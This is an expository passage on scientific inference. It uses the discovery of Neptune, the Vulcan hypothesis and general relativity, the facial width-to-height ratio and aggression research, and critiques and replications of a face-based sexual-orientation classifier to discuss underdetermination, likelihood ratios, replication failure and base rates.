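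Le Verrier reasoned as he had about Uranus. A heavier Venus could produce the extra motion, but it would also disturb the Earth more than astronomers had observed. He proposed that a planet, or a ring of small bodies, circled the Sun inside Mercury's orbit. A country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, then wrote that he had seen a dark spot cross the Sun that March. Le Verrier visited him, believed him, and calculated an orbit of about 20 days for the new planet, which became known as Vulcan. But the size of the spot implied a mass only about a seventeenth of Mercury's, far too little to explain the extra motion.

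Sightings continued for two decades, but Vulcan did not appear when astronomers expected it. Two observers reported it during the solar eclipse of 1878, while others watching the same eclipse saw nothing. Photographs from eclipses between 1901 and 1908 showed no such planet.

Asaph Hall tried changing the law of gravity. If the force falls off with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2, Mercury's perihelion moves by the right amount. But the same change would turn the Moon's orbit by about an extra 140 arcseconds per century, and Ernest Brown's detailed calculations of the Moon's motion ruled that out.

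In November 1915 Albert Einstein showed that his new theory of gravity, general relativity, gives an extra advance per orbit of

$$\Delta\varphi=\frac{6\pi GM}{c^2a(1-e^2)},$$

where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, and a and e the size and eccentricity of the orbit. For Mercury this comes to about 0.10 arcseconds per orbit, or 43 per century. Every quantity in the formula was already known from other measurements, so Einstein had nothing to adjust. For distant Uranus the effect is only about 0.002 arcseconds per century, and astronomers in 1846 could not have noticed it.

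### Which assumption to give up

Predicting the position of Uranus or Mercury required Newton's law, a list of the bodies that pull on the planet, their masses, and assumptions about the instruments. A failed prediction shows only that at least one of these is false. The list of bodies turned out to be incomplete for Uranus, while the predictions for Mercury failed because Newton's law itself was wrong.

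The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) that an experiment never tests a single hypothesis in isolation, only a whole group. He thought physicists had to rely on good sense to decide which hypothesis to change. W. V. Quine went further in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), writing that any statement can be "held true come what may" if we make drastic enough changes elsewhere. For instance, a follower of Tycho could explain Bessel's parallax by supposing that all the stars share the Sun's yearly motion around the Earth.

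Quine is right that such repairs are always logically possible, but some are better than others. A new planet should be visible and should disturb other bodies, and Neptune passed that kind of check. Vulcan did not, and Hall's law did not fit the Moon's motion. One could always assume that Vulcan was invisible, but that would explain only why no one had seen it.

### Comparing a theory with its rivals

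Probability theory gives a way to measure how much a success counts. Let E be the observed success, T the theory and R a rival. By Bayes' theorem,

$$\frac{P(T\mid E)}{P(R\mid E)}=\frac{P(T)}{P(R)}\times\frac{P(E\mid T)}{P(E\mid R)}.$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. However accurate T's prediction is, its success supports T over R only to the extent that it was less probable under R than under T. The planets' positions give a ratio of 1 for Copernicus and Tycho, so centuries of such observations could not favor one over the other. The phases of Venus were nearly impossible under Ptolemy's arrangement but certain under Copernicus's or Tycho's.

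If Le Verrier's calculation had been worthless, a planet at a random point along the zodiac would have been within one degree of his predicted position about once in 180 tries. Finding Neptune that close is therefore strong evidence that he wasn't just lucky. But the discovery in 1846 supported Newton's theory about as much as it supported general relativity, which nobody had yet thought of. Both theories lead to the same planet, so the likelihood ratio between them is practically 1.

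Suppose that unknown matter near the Sun was equally likely to produce any advance in Mercury's perihelion between 0 and 100 arcseconds per century, and that observation puts the true figure between 42 and 44. The unknown matter then gives that result a probability of 2%, while general relativity makes it nearly certain, so on this rough calculation the observation favors general relativity by about 50 to 1. We could choose an amount of matter that yields exactly 43 arcseconds, but we would be basing that choice on the data we were trying to explain.

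A closely related idea is Deborah Mayo's severe test, which a hypothesis would be unlikely to pass if it were false. Severity is hard to assess because "false" covers every rival, including those nobody has described, and we cannot calculate how probable a success would be under a theory we haven't thought of.

Scientists often accept a theory because they have eliminated the alternatives. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), Kyle Stanford argues that they have repeatedly failed to conceive of alternatives that the evidence supported equally well. Le Verrier's treatment of Mercury fits this pattern, since nobody had thought of the correct explanation in 1859. The concern is weaker for a modest claim such as "there is a planet near this point in the sky", which anyone with a good telescope can check, than for a claim about what gravity is.

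### Is success a miracle?

Hilary Putnam wrote in 1975 that realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". Realism here is the view that our best theories are at least roughly true, including what they say about things we cannot observe. In likelihood terms, Putnam claimed that great success is probable if a theory is roughly true and very improbable if it is not.

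Even if that is so, the conclusion depends on what share of candidate theories are false. If one candidate in 1,000 is true, true theories always succeed, and 1% of false ones succeed by accident, then about ten false theories will succeed for every true one, and a successful theory is still probably false. Nobody knows the real proportions, so the argument depends on an assumption about them.

Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, disputes the connection between a theory's success and whether its central terms refer to real things. He lists twelve once-successful theories whose central terms refer to nothing, including the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the phlogiston theory of burning, and the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light. He also gives examples of theories that were about real things but did badly. Eighteenth-century chemists mostly gave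 up on atoms, and Wegener's theory of continental drift was unsuccessful for some thirty years.

Laudan counts a theory as successful if it has "worked well", and some of his examples are easier to answer than others. The predictions of ancient astronomy came from its circles, which would have given the same positions without crystalline spheres, so their accuracy was never much evidence for the spheres. The aether is a harder case. Augustin Fresnel's theory, in which light was a wave in the aether, implied that the shadow of a small disc should have a bright spot at its centre. This seemed absurd, but experiment confirmed it.

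Many realists have therefore narrowed their claim. *The Historical Challenge to Realism and Essential Deployment* (Alai 2021) states the no-miracles argument in terms of novel and risky predictions, and selective realists credit only the parts of a theory that produced such successes. On this view, Fresnel's bright spot supports the wave equations but not the aether. Critics reply that false assumptions have also led to novel predictions. Timothy Lyons cites the assumptions that Adams and Le Verrier used to find Neptune, and *Did Ptolemy make novel predictions?* (Carman and Díez 2015) adds the example of Earth-centred astronomy. Selective realists have a fair answer in the case of Neptune, because the calculation got the planet's direction right despite getting its distance wrong.

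Worrall argues in "Structural Realism: The Best of Both Worlds?" (1989) that the structure of a successful theory survives even when its picture of the world does not. Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism replaced Fresnel's account of light but kept his equations for how much light a surface reflects. In an even older example, Copernicus's system kept S + P from Ptolemy's model of Mars but dropped the epicycle. Díez, Recio and Carman (2022), in *Does Explaining Past Success Require (Enough) Retention?*, use the change from Ptolemy's astronomy to Kepler's to test whether enough of an old theory has to survive for us to explain its success.

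The part of a theory that survives is much easier to identify afterwards than beforehand. According to Laudan, Maxwell thought the aether was better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in natural philosophy. If Maxwell could not tell which part of the theory of light would last, a structural realist today may not be able to tell which parts of current physics will.

Van Fraassen avoids the problem by holding that accepting a theory means believing only that it is right about what we can observe. He counts distant planets as observable, because a person who travelled close enough could see them, so he can believe in Neptune and reject Vulcan without taking a position on curved spacetime. He also argues that we can explain the success of science without appealing to a miracle or to the truth of its theories, since scientists discard the theories that fail. This explains why the surviving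 theories fit the evidence so far, but it explains less well why one of them should pass a new test, as general relativity did in 1919, when astronomers measured how far the Sun bends starlight and the results supported Einstein's figure of 1.75 arcseconds.

### Predicting and fitting afterwards

Many people feel that a theory deserves more credit for predicting a fact than for accommodating it (being built to fit it). Patrick Maher illustrated this with a thought experiment. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and guesses the hundredth. Another announces all 100 in advance and gets the first 99 right. We would trust the second person's hundredth guess far more, because 99 lucky guesses are so unlikely that the person probably has some reliable method. Marc Lange replied that the difference nearly disappears if the tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails, since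 anyone can then see the pattern. In his view, prediction matters only as a sign that the results support one another.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, trace the advantage to the risk of fitting noise. They imagine Penny, who builds a theory from part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, and Annie, who builds hers from all of it. If we know both theories, we can compare them with a score due to the statistician Hirotugu Akaike:

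$$\log P(\text{data}\mid \text{best-fitting version})-k,$$

where k is the number of adjustable quantities. An epicycle adds three (a radius, a speed and a starting angle), so it improves the score only if it makes the data more than about 20 times as probable. Once we have the scores, it makes no difference who predicted what. But often we don't know how somebody arrived at a theory, and then Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit.

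So fitting a claim to data already in hand is not always a fault. Mayo gives the example of a teacher who adds up a class's test scores and reports the average. That average comes entirely from the data, and it could hardly be wrong.

General relativity shows why it can matter less whether a theory came before the data than how many adjustable quantities it has. Astronomers had known about Mercury's extra 43 arcseconds for decades before the theory, yet philosophers usually count the figure as a prediction. *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* (Dellsén 2025) gives the reason that the figure seemingly played no role in the theory's construction. This slightly understates its role, because Einstein tested an earlier version in 1913, got 18 arcseconds, and later gave this as one of his reasons for abandoning that version. But the final equations contain no quantity that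 he could have tuned to get 43, and anyone can check this without knowing his intentions.

Dellsén himself argues that accommodation has an advantage too. People who already have a hypothesis may be tempted to manipulate or invent data to support it, but data collected before the hypothesis existed cannot have been faked for that purpose. Expecting a particular result can also mislead an honest observer. Le Verrier measured Mercury's motion 56 years before general relativity existed, so he cannot have been looking for Einstein's number, but most of the people who reported seeing Vulcan already knew they were supposed to find a planet there.

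## Facial width and aggressive behaviour

Psychologists who studied wide faces and aggression had a reasonable explanation for a link between the two before anyone had firmly established that the link existed. Astronomers, by contrast, invented the planet Vulcan to explain a real fact, the extra motion of Mercury's perihelion.

The facial width-to-height ratio is the distance between the left and right cheekbones divided by the distance from the upper lip to the brow. A face 13 centimetres wide with 7 centimetres between lip and brow has a ratio of 1.86, about the average for men. In a 2007 study of skulls, Weston, Friday and Liò reported that men and women begin to differ in this ratio at puberty, when testosterone rises in boys, and that body size does not explain the difference.

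*In your face* (Carré and McCormick, 2008) examined whether the ratio also predicts how aggressive a man is. Carré and McCormick suggested that testosterone in adolescence might influence both facial growth and the development of the nervous system. Testosterone would then be a common cause of face shape and behaviour, like Z in the three-structure example.

### Students and hockey players

Carré and McCormick first had 37 male and 51 female students play a computer game for points worth money. Each student believed that a partner in another room sometimes stole a point, though the partner was a program. The students could steal points back but not keep them, so stealing gained them nothing and took time away from earning. Carré and McCormick counted this stealing as aggression. It correlated with the facial ratio at 0.38 among the men, but the ratio did not predict it among the women.

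They then studied ice hockey, where players get penalties for fighting, elbowing and hitting opponents with the stick. The correlation between the ratio and penalty minutes per game was 0.54 for 21 players at a university and 0.30 for 112 professionals on the six Canadian teams of the National Hockey League (NHL). It was positive within each of the six teams.

Carré and McCormick did not test the proposed mechanism, because they did not measure testosterone. They also mentioned another possible explanation, that aggressive men tilt their heads back in photographs, which makes the face look shorter and raises the ratio.

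Other researchers soon reported that wide-faced men were more likely to exploit a partner's trust, deceive people in negotiations and cheat at dice. Kosinski (2017) looked at ten landmark results and reported an average sample of 40 participants, though the sizes listed in the paper average 45 and one sample consisted of capuchin monkeys. Seven of the ten results had p-values of 0.04 or 0.05. A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least this strong if there is no real relation, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Studies of a real and sizeable effect should often produce much smaller values. Kosinski suspected that some researchers had left null results unpublished or had chosen among several analyses.

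### Why small samples exaggerate

In a sample of n people, a correlation r is significant only if

$$|r|>\frac{t}{\sqrt{t^2+n-2}},$$

where t is about 2 (2.09 for 21 people). With 21 hockey players, r has to exceed about 0.43. If the true correlation is 0.05, any significant result from such a sample is at least eight times too large. Statisticians call this a type M error, for magnitude. If journals publish mostly significant results, their readers see mostly overestimates.

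The table shows how this would affect samples like Carré and McCormick's if the true correlation were 0.05.

| Men in the sample | Smallest significant correlation | Average significant positive correlation | Correlation that Carré and McCormick reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.43 | about 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 37 | 0.32 | about 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 112 | 0.19 | about 0.23 | 0.30 |

Luck is a poor explanation for all three reported correlations together, although their values are close to what we would expect if only lucky samples had been published. If the true correlation were 0.05, samples of these sizes would give a significant positive result only 4%, 5% and 7% of the time, so all three would do so about once in 7,000 tries. Something else probably contributed, such as a choice among analyses, a stronger relation in these groups, or another variable.

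Body weight is one possible explanation for the link between facial width and aggression. Deaner et al. (2012) repeated the hockey study with players from the whole NHL and found that weight predicted aggression but the facial ratio did not. Goetz (2013) describes the correlation between the ratio and aggression in that study as marginal (p = 0.057).

### Kosinski's 137,163 faces

Kosinski used data from myPersonality, a Facebook app that gave people psychological tests and let them donate their scores and profile pictures to research. The app had collected about two million pictures. A program called Face++ marked 83 points on each face, including points on the cheekbones and upper lip, and Kosinski computed the ratio from those points.

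To check the program, Kosinski selected clear, front-facing pictures of 1,692 people, and two assistants who did not know the hypothesis measured the faces by hand. The program's ratios correlated with the assistants' at 0.86, and the two assistants' ratios correlated with each other at the same level. Kosinski then relaxed the rules on picture quality and head angle, which gave 170,241 usable pictures of 137,163 people.

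Kosinski compared the ratio with 55 psychological scales, including the "big five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), 30 narrower traits, impulsiveness, intelligence and interest in violence. For the big five, the correlations were between 0.010 and 0.075 in size. All were statistically significant, but in a sample of 55,458 men even a correlation of 0.01 is significant. The five traits together accounted for 0.5% of the variance in men's ratios and 1% in women's.

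Some of these weak correlations were the opposite of what the aggression hypothesis predicts. People with wider faces described themselves as slightly more agreeable and reported less interest in things like weapons and drugs. The Big Five correlations were all a little stronger in women, although the hypothesis was about men.

Some of the 55 scales had smaller samples. Only 223 men had taken the test of anger, the trait closest to aggression. The correlation between facial width and anger was −0.13, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.26 to almost exactly zero, so wide-faced men if anything reported less anger. For overall impulsiveness, with 347 men, the interval ran from −0.14 to 0.07. This interval rules out a correlation like the 0.54 from the university hockey players, but not one of 0.05.

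### The case for a small effect

The most obvious objection to Kosinski's study is that people may not describe their own bad behaviour honestly, and questionnaires measure aggression much less directly than observing hockey fights does. *A Case of Evolutionary Mismatch?* (2019) partly answers this with a survey of more than 1,000 business executives and of people who knew them well, which found very little evidence that the ratio predicts antisocial tendencies. However, executives are an unusual group, and this survey also relied on questionnaires.

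Measurement was also imperfect. When Kosinski had two pictures of the same person, the two ratios had a correlation of only 0.60. Random errors of this kind weaken a correlation, and the standard correction is to divide by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For conscientiousness in women, one of the strongest relations, this gives

$$\frac{0.075}{\sqrt{0.60\times0.92}}\approx0.10,$$

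where 0.92 is the reliability of the questionnaire. Poor photographs can't account for the difference between Kosinski's results and those from the small samples.

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, give better support for the original claim. Haselhuhn, Ormiston and Wong (2015), in *Men's Facial Width-to-Height Ratio Predicts Aggression*, found an average correlation of 0.11 across 4,141 men, with a confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.14. The average was 0.21 in laboratory studies and 0.09 in field studies, which had almost six times as many men. Small studies with weak or negative results seemed to be missing, but Haselhuhn and colleagues calculated that halving the average would take about 22 more null studies. They concluded that missing studies were unlikely to explain the whole effect.

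Their list of studies gives some reason to think even 0.11 is too high. The correlations average 0.32 in the seven samples with fewer than 60 men and 0.09 in the four with more than 400. One of those four is odd evidence that wider-faced men are more aggressive, because it found that narrow-faced men were more likely to die from violence. The other three, including Deaner's NHL players at 0.062, average about 0.06.

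In *Evidence from Meta-Analyses of the Facial Width-to-Height Ratio*, Geniole, Denson and colleagues (2015), a team that included Carré and McCormick, found a correlation of 0.13 between the ratio and aggression in men. The correlation was 0.16 when they included other threatening behaviour, such as cheating and prejudice. The average was 0.17 for studies that observed behaviour and 0.14 for those that relied on self-reports. This small gap suggests that questionnaires are not the main reason for Kosinski's weak results, although only five samples used them. Smaller samples tended to give larger effects, and Geniole and colleagues warned that their average might be too high.

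A meta-analysis also depends on judgements about individual studies. One study of Mexican criminals found no support for the hypothesis but did not fully report its results. Haselhuhn and colleagues entered its correlation as zero. Geniole and colleagues estimated it from a graph as −0.34, then excluded it as an outlier.

The claim has since had at least one success in a fairly large sample. In *Facial width‐to‐height ratio predicts fighting success*, Caton, Hannan and Dixson (2022) studied 520 professional mixed-martial-arts fighters and confirmed an earlier finding that fighters with wider faces were more successful. The result held after they adjusted for body mass index and number of fights (p = 0.004). This is respectable evidence that the ratio predicts something about fighters. But winning also takes strength and skill, so it is less clear that the ratio predicts aggression.

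### Testosterone, weight and the rest of the face

In *Facial Width-To-Height Ratio (fWHR) Is Not Associated with Adolescent Testosterone Levels*, Hodges-Simeon, Hanson Sobraske and colleagues (2016) directly tested the proposed mechanism, that testosterone widens the face. They measured testosterone in the saliva of 75 Tsimane boys and young men in the Bolivian Amazon, aged 8 to 23, because the face takes its adult shape in adolescence. If the mechanism were right, the ratio should rise with both age and testosterone, but its correlations were −0.03 with age and 0.13 with testosterone, and neither was significant.

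Only one of the five predictions that Hodges-Simeon and colleagues tested held. Among boys of the same age, those with more testosterone had somewhat higher facial width-to-height ratios. The share of the face's height that lies below the brows had a correlation of 0.57 with testosterone. The sample was therefore large enough to detect a feature that changes strongly as testosterone rises, but the width-to-height ratio showed no such strong change.

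The evidence from adults is mixed but mostly negative. *The influence of income and testosterone on the validity of facial width-to-height* (2018) reports no link between the ratio and men's testosterone levels. It also cites an earlier study that found a small positive correlation and an analysis of seven samples that found no significant correlation. Adult testosterone levels test the proposed effect only indirectly, because it happens in adolescence.

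In *Updating evidence on facial metrics* (2025), Jones, Kordsmeyer and colleagues questioned the sex difference that the testosterone account started from. They measured 1,949 faces in five ways and adjusted for height and weight. Women had slightly higher ratios than men, but the difference was smaller than a change of camera lens can produce. Heavier people had higher ratios and taller people had lower ones. Jones and colleagues therefore suggested that the link with aggression may be a by-product of weight, although they did not measure aggression.

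We can estimate how much of the link between facial width and aggression body mass could explain. Geniole and colleagues put the correlation between the ratio and body mass index at 0.31. If body mass were the only connection between the ratio and aggression, the correlation between them would be 0.31 times the correlation between body mass and aggression. To produce the meta-analytic figure of 0.11, body mass would need a correlation of about 0.35 with aggression, which seems unlikely. To produce 0.05, it would need only 0.16. Geniole and colleagues also note that several studies got similar results with and without adjusting for body mass, so body mass is a plausible confounder but probably doesn't fully explain every positive result.

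Perhaps a single ratio is too crude. Gkantidis, Tsikouriadou and colleagues (2026), in *Facial shape and self-perceived personality traits in young adults*, took three-dimensional photographs of 399 women and 214 men and described each face with 1,021 points, which should capture far more than its width and height. They compared face shape with answers to standard personality questionnaires. The only trait associated with face shape was self-esteem, and only in women. This is further evidence against a strong relation between faces and self-reported personality, though 214 men are too few to exclude a weak one.

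### What a failed replication removes

The larger studies weaken the information claim first. Suppose we compare two men and guess that the one with the wider face is more aggressive. If facial width and aggression are both normally distributed, we would be right about 68% of the time with a correlation of 0.54, and about 53% of the time with a correlation of 0.10. The larger studies have not shown that the correlation is exactly zero, but the remaining correlation is nearly useless for judging an individual.

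Carré and McCormick proposed the testosterone account to explain a correlation that now looks very small and may come partly from weight. Testosterone could still affect both faces and aggression, but the hockey results are no longer much evidence that it does. If the correlation had stayed at 0.54, however, a wide face would have been a useful sign that a player would get penalties, even if the testosterone account had been wrong.

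We can also infer little about other facial measures from the failure of one. In *Do Broader Faces Signal Antisocial Traits?*, an article from the Association for Psychological Science, Kosinski argues that faces are probably linked to psychological traits, but that the links "might be more complex than just facial-width-to-height ratio". Some other predictions from photographs, including those of political views, have held up in new samples.

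Researchers can also respond to a failed replication by proposing a new mechanism. *A Case of Evolutionary Mismatch?* suggests that wide faces were associated with antisocial behaviour in our ancestors' environment, and that people still distrust them although the association has disappeared. Geniole and colleagues had found that observers judged wide-faced people as more threatening, with a correlation of 0.46. But *Is facial width-to-height ratio reliably associated with social inferences?* questions whether the ratio reliably affects such judgements. If it doesn't, this explanation "may not be needed" either.

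## Sexual orientation and politics predicted from photographs

Predictions of sexual orientation from photographs have held up better than the link between facial width and aggression, which nearly disappeared in larger samples. In *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation* (2018), Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski reported that a computer model, given photographs of a gay person and a straight person, could often identify which was which. Other researchers have since got similar results with new photographs. Wang and Kosinski also connected their result to hormones before birth, but the replications provide little support for that connection.

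### From dating profiles to hormones

Wang and Kosinski collected 35,326 photographs of white Americans from a dating website. About half showed people looking for a partner of the same sex. They cropped each photograph to the face and ran it through VGGFace, a neural network that other researchers had trained to recognise celebrities. VGGFace turns a face into 4,096 numbers. They condensed these to 500 and fed them to two logistic regressions, one for men and one for women, which were in effect probes of VGGFace's activations.

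With one photograph per person, the AUC was 0.81 for men and 0.71 for women. With five, it rose to 0.91 and 0.83. People recruited online to judge the same photographs scored 0.61 for men and 0.54 for women. Wang and Kosinski have also given the model's single-photograph figure for women as 74%, but Leuner (2018), in *A Replication Study*, quotes 0.71 from their paper, as do critics of that paper.

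According to the prenatal hormone theory, gay men were exposed to less male hormone than usual in the womb, and lesbians to more. These hormones also influence how the face grows, so the theory predicts slightly feminine faces in gay men and slightly masculine ones in lesbians. Wang and Kosinski saw this pattern when they averaged the faces that their model rated most and least likely to be gay. They also trained a model only on the positions of points on the face. With five photographs per person, its AUC was 0.85 for men and 0.70 for women, and the outline of the face alone gave 0.75 and 0.63. People can't easily change the outline of their face, so Wang and Kosinski thought grooming was an unlikely explanation.

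Calling Bullshit's *Machine learning about sexual orientation?* (2017), a case study from a university course on misleading uses of data, points out that an early draft of the paper said the results gave "strong support" to the hormone theory. Kosinski and Wang are more cautious in their replies to critics in *Author Note*, where they write that agreement with the theory "does not prove that theory" and treat the agreement as a sign that their classifier works properly.

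Even this weaker use of the theory has a problem, because gay people may present themselves in less gender-typical ways. Wang and Kosinski themselves report that the lesbians in the photographs wore less eye make-up than the straight women, smiled less and more often wore baseball caps. Such differences would make gay people's average photographs look less gender-typical whatever their hormone exposure in the womb, so the finding is about as probable without the hormone theory as with it. Gender-typical looks also accounted for little of the classifier's success. When Wang and Kosinski used a model of gender alone, they detected gay men with only 57% accuracy and gay women with 58%.

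Calling Bullshit adds that this test could hardly have counted against the theory, because if the faces had not differed, its supporters could have said that the hormones mainly affect behaviour. Even if the faces do differ in shape, the cause might be shared genes, something that happens after birth, or habits of diet and exercise that vary with sexual orientation.

### Glasses, eyeshadow and camera angles

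Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell give the best-known alternative explanation in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* They argue that the classifier mostly picked up grooming, lifestyle and the way people take pictures of themselves. They asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions. Straight women wore eyeshadow much more often than lesbians. Gay men and women wore glasses more often than straight people, and were more likely to say they liked how they looked in them.

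The survey also pointed to ordinary explanations for two differences that Wang and Kosinski had tentatively linked to hormones. Gay men seemed to have less facial hair. Among men under 31, straight men were 75% more likely to have a beard, goatee or moustache, but the difference was gone among men in their forties. Fashion could easily produce that pattern, while a lasting effect of hormones before birth should not fade so completely with age. Straight men also looked darker, possibly because they were 29% more likely to work outdoors.

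To see how far such habits could go, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues considered pairs of women, one straight and one lesbian. Their rule was to guess that a woman who wears eyeshadow is the straight one, and to toss a coin if both or neither wear it. If a share s of straight women and a share l of lesbians wear eyeshadow, the rule is right with probability

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{s-l}{2}.$$

It was right 63% of the time, which implies a gap of about 26 percentage points between the two groups. Six more questions, about things like lipstick, hair length and outdoor work, raised the accuracy to 70%, almost the same as the 71% from photographs. Height, a physical difference, was much less useful. Lesbians in the survey were about twice as likely as straight women to be taller than five feet nine, but guessing that the taller woman was the lesbian was right only 51% of the time.

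This is good evidence that self-presentation could produce the classifier's accuracy for women. It is less convincing for men, because Agüera y Arcas and colleagues give no matching figure for them and the classifier did better on men. Survey answers also don't show what the classifier used.

Camera angle might explain why the positions of points on the face were informative, which make-up can't. A photograph taken from below makes the chin look larger and the nose shorter. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suggest that straight men tend to photograph themselves from slightly below and straight women from above, while gay people hold the camera level. In the averaged faces, the nostrils are more visible in straight men than in gay men, and more visible in lesbians than in straight women, which fits this idea.

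One of Kosinski and Wang's answers is that VGGFace learned to recognise the same person in different photographs, so its numbers should mostly reflect lasting features. This is reasonable, but other tests suggest that the numbers also contain plenty of temporary detail. Tom White, a researcher in New Zealand, used VGGFace's output to tell smiling from neutral faces with 92% accuracy, and to identify every face that was turned to the right in a set of 576 images.

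The classifier also worked on Facebook pictures, but this doesn't rule out an effect of self-presentation, because people choose their Facebook pictures too. In an earlier study that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite, human judges could identify gay men with about 58% accuracy from pictures on Facebook, but with only 52% accuracy when friends had posted the pictures. The gay men in Wang and Kosinski's Facebook sample were also unusually open about their orientation. They had all liked at least two pages with names such as "I love being gay", as Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018) note in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*.

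Kosinski and Wang also argue that the dating photographs can't have been especially revealing, because human judges did no better with them than judges in past studies had done with laboratory portraits. Calling Bullshit gives a reason to doubt this. People are bad at working out how much a cap, a beard and a pair of glasses should jointly shift a guess, and these judges had no practice. Similarly, an algorithm trained on thousands of blackjack hands would beat casual players even if both saw the same cards.

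Kosinski and Wang's reply about privacy is much stronger. They say they meant the study as a warning, and that the danger to gay people would remain even if grooming explained everything, since many grooming choices are unconscious or hard to give up. They are right, because a government that wanted to find gay people could use accurate predictions without knowing why they were accurate.

### The replication

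John Leuner, a master's student at the University of Pretoria, repeated the main tests with 20,910 photographs of 10,372 people from many countries. Leuner also tried a new model that received each face only as a grid of 25 coloured squares, which is too coarse to show the shape of a nose or jaw.

| Model or judge, with one photograph per person | AUC for men | AUC for women |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Kosinski, network features | 0.81 | 0.71 |
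| Wang and Kosinski, human judges | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Leuner, network features | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Leuner, positions of facial points | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Leuner, 25 coloured squares | 0.63 | 0.72 |

The prediction clearly replicated, but the details changed. Wang and Kosinski's model was more accurate for men, and Leuner's was more accurate for women. In Leuner's study, the eyes were the most informative feature, and the outline of the face, which had been important evidence for a physical difference, was among the least informative. If hormones gave gay people a characteristic facial shape, we would expect roughly the same features to stand out in both samples.

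The 25 squares predicted orientation as well as the facial points did. Leuner found that photographs of straight women and gay men tended to be brighter, and lists possible causes that include skin, make-up, studio lighting, editing and the way different websites compress images. The websites are particularly suspect because all the straight people's photographs came from one general dating site, while about nine in ten of the gay people's photographs that Leuner downloaded came from two sites that cater only to gay users. If the final sample kept those proportions, a classifier that identified the site perfectly would have an AUC of about 0.95 without any information about the face. The actual scores were much lower, so the models can't have identified the site that well, but even weak information about the site would have raised their scores.

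Some of Leuner's other tests count against the simplest versions of the grooming explanation. The AUC for men hardly changed, at 0.67, when equal shares of the gay and straight men had facial hair, and it was also 0.67 when equal shares wore glasses. Neither feature can be the main one that distinguished gay men from straight men in this sample.

Five of the six correlations between head pose and sexual orientation were weak but statistically significant, although Leuner also concluded that the two do not correlate. The largest correlation was 0.16, for how far men tilted their heads to one side. If the tilts follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.16 gives an AUC of about 0.59, which is not trivial compared with the full model's 0.68. But tilting the head sideways does not change the distances between facial points, so it can't explain the success of the model that used those distances. The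 upward or downward angle that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues emphasised had correlations of only 0.03 for men and 0.10 for women. Leuner had discarded photographs taken from steep angles, which may have reduced these correlations.

Leuner also tested whether deliberate changes of appearance would alter the predicted label. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had each posed for two photographs, one meant to look stereotypically straight and the other stereotypically gay, with changes to glasses, facial hair, make-up and camera angle. All three of Leuner's models gave each person's two photographs the same label. Leuner put the probability of this at 1 in 512 if every label were an independent coin toss.

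Coin tosses are a poor comparison, though, because the two photographs of each person had similar lighting, backgrounds and clothes. The model that received only coloured squares also passed the test, so passing doesn't require information about facial structure. A score could also change a lot without changing the label. The test does suggest that glasses and a new camera angle don't always change the result, but six photographs of three people are too few to estimate how often they do.

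### Blurred faces and strips of background

In *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022), Dawei Wang, who did not co-write the original paper, altered the images more systematically. Wang reports that gay people on a dating website more often wore glasses and that gay men uploaded brighter pictures. Wang then masked more and more of each image until only a thin border of background remained. Even the border predicted sexual orientation better than chance, and so did just three numbers, the average brightness of the red, green and blue in the picture.

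The wall behind someone's head contains no trace of prenatal hormones, so the border test proves that part of the information in such photographs comes from how people take and choose them. It does not prove that Wang and Kosinski's classifier relied on the background. Wang and Kosinski cropped their photographs closely, and when they mapped which areas affected the prediction, the face mattered and the background hardly did. They count Leuner's and Dawei Wang's studies as successful replications, which is fair for the prediction itself.

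Comparing other groups would help show how surprising the original accuracy was. Gelman and colleagues suggest training classifiers to separate, for example, the users of two dating sites for straight people, or driving-licence photographs from two states. If those classifiers reached an AUC of 0.7 or 0.8, nobody would infer that the groups differed in their hormones.

In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) ran an experiment in which biology could play no part. They took 1,002 AI-generated faces and asked image models from Google and OpenAI to make each one look "gay" and, separately, "straight". New classifiers distinguished the two sets with 83% to 88% accuracy. When both sets came from the same request, accuracy was close to 50%. Stereotypes about appearance are therefore enough to produce high accuracy, although an image model may exaggerate habits that real people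 follow only loosely.

### Who gets flagged

An accurate classifier can still be wrong about most of the people it flags, if the group it is meant to find is small. Suppose that 5% of a population is gay, and that a classifier flags 80% of gay people (its sensitivity) and clears 80% of straight people (its specificity). Among 1,000 people, it flags 40 of the 50 who are gay and 190 of the 950 who are straight. The share of flagged people who are gay is

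$$\frac{0.05\times0.8}{0.05\times0.8+0.95\times0.2}=\frac{40}{230}\approx17\%.$$

Gelman and colleagues give a similar example in which 4% of people are gay and the classifier is 90% accurate in both groups, so only 27% of the people it flags as gay are gay. In the 5% example, the classifier would have to correctly classify about 96% of straight people for half of its flags to be correct.

An AUC of 0.81 is also less impressive than 80% accuracy in both groups. If the scores of gay and straight people follow bell curves of equal width, a model with this AUC can correctly classify about 73% of each group, and then only about 13% of the people it flags as gay are gay.

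Kosinski and Wang reply that a classifier can be used to flag fewer people. They describe 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, and a classifier with an AUC of 0.91, roughly what they achieved with five photographs per man. Of the 100 men with the highest scores, 47 were gay, as were 23 of the top 30 and nine of the top ten. Without any assumption about why the classifier works, these figures show that it could be dangerous to the few people with very high scores, even though it would be very bad at sorting a whole population.

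### Political views from laboratory portraits

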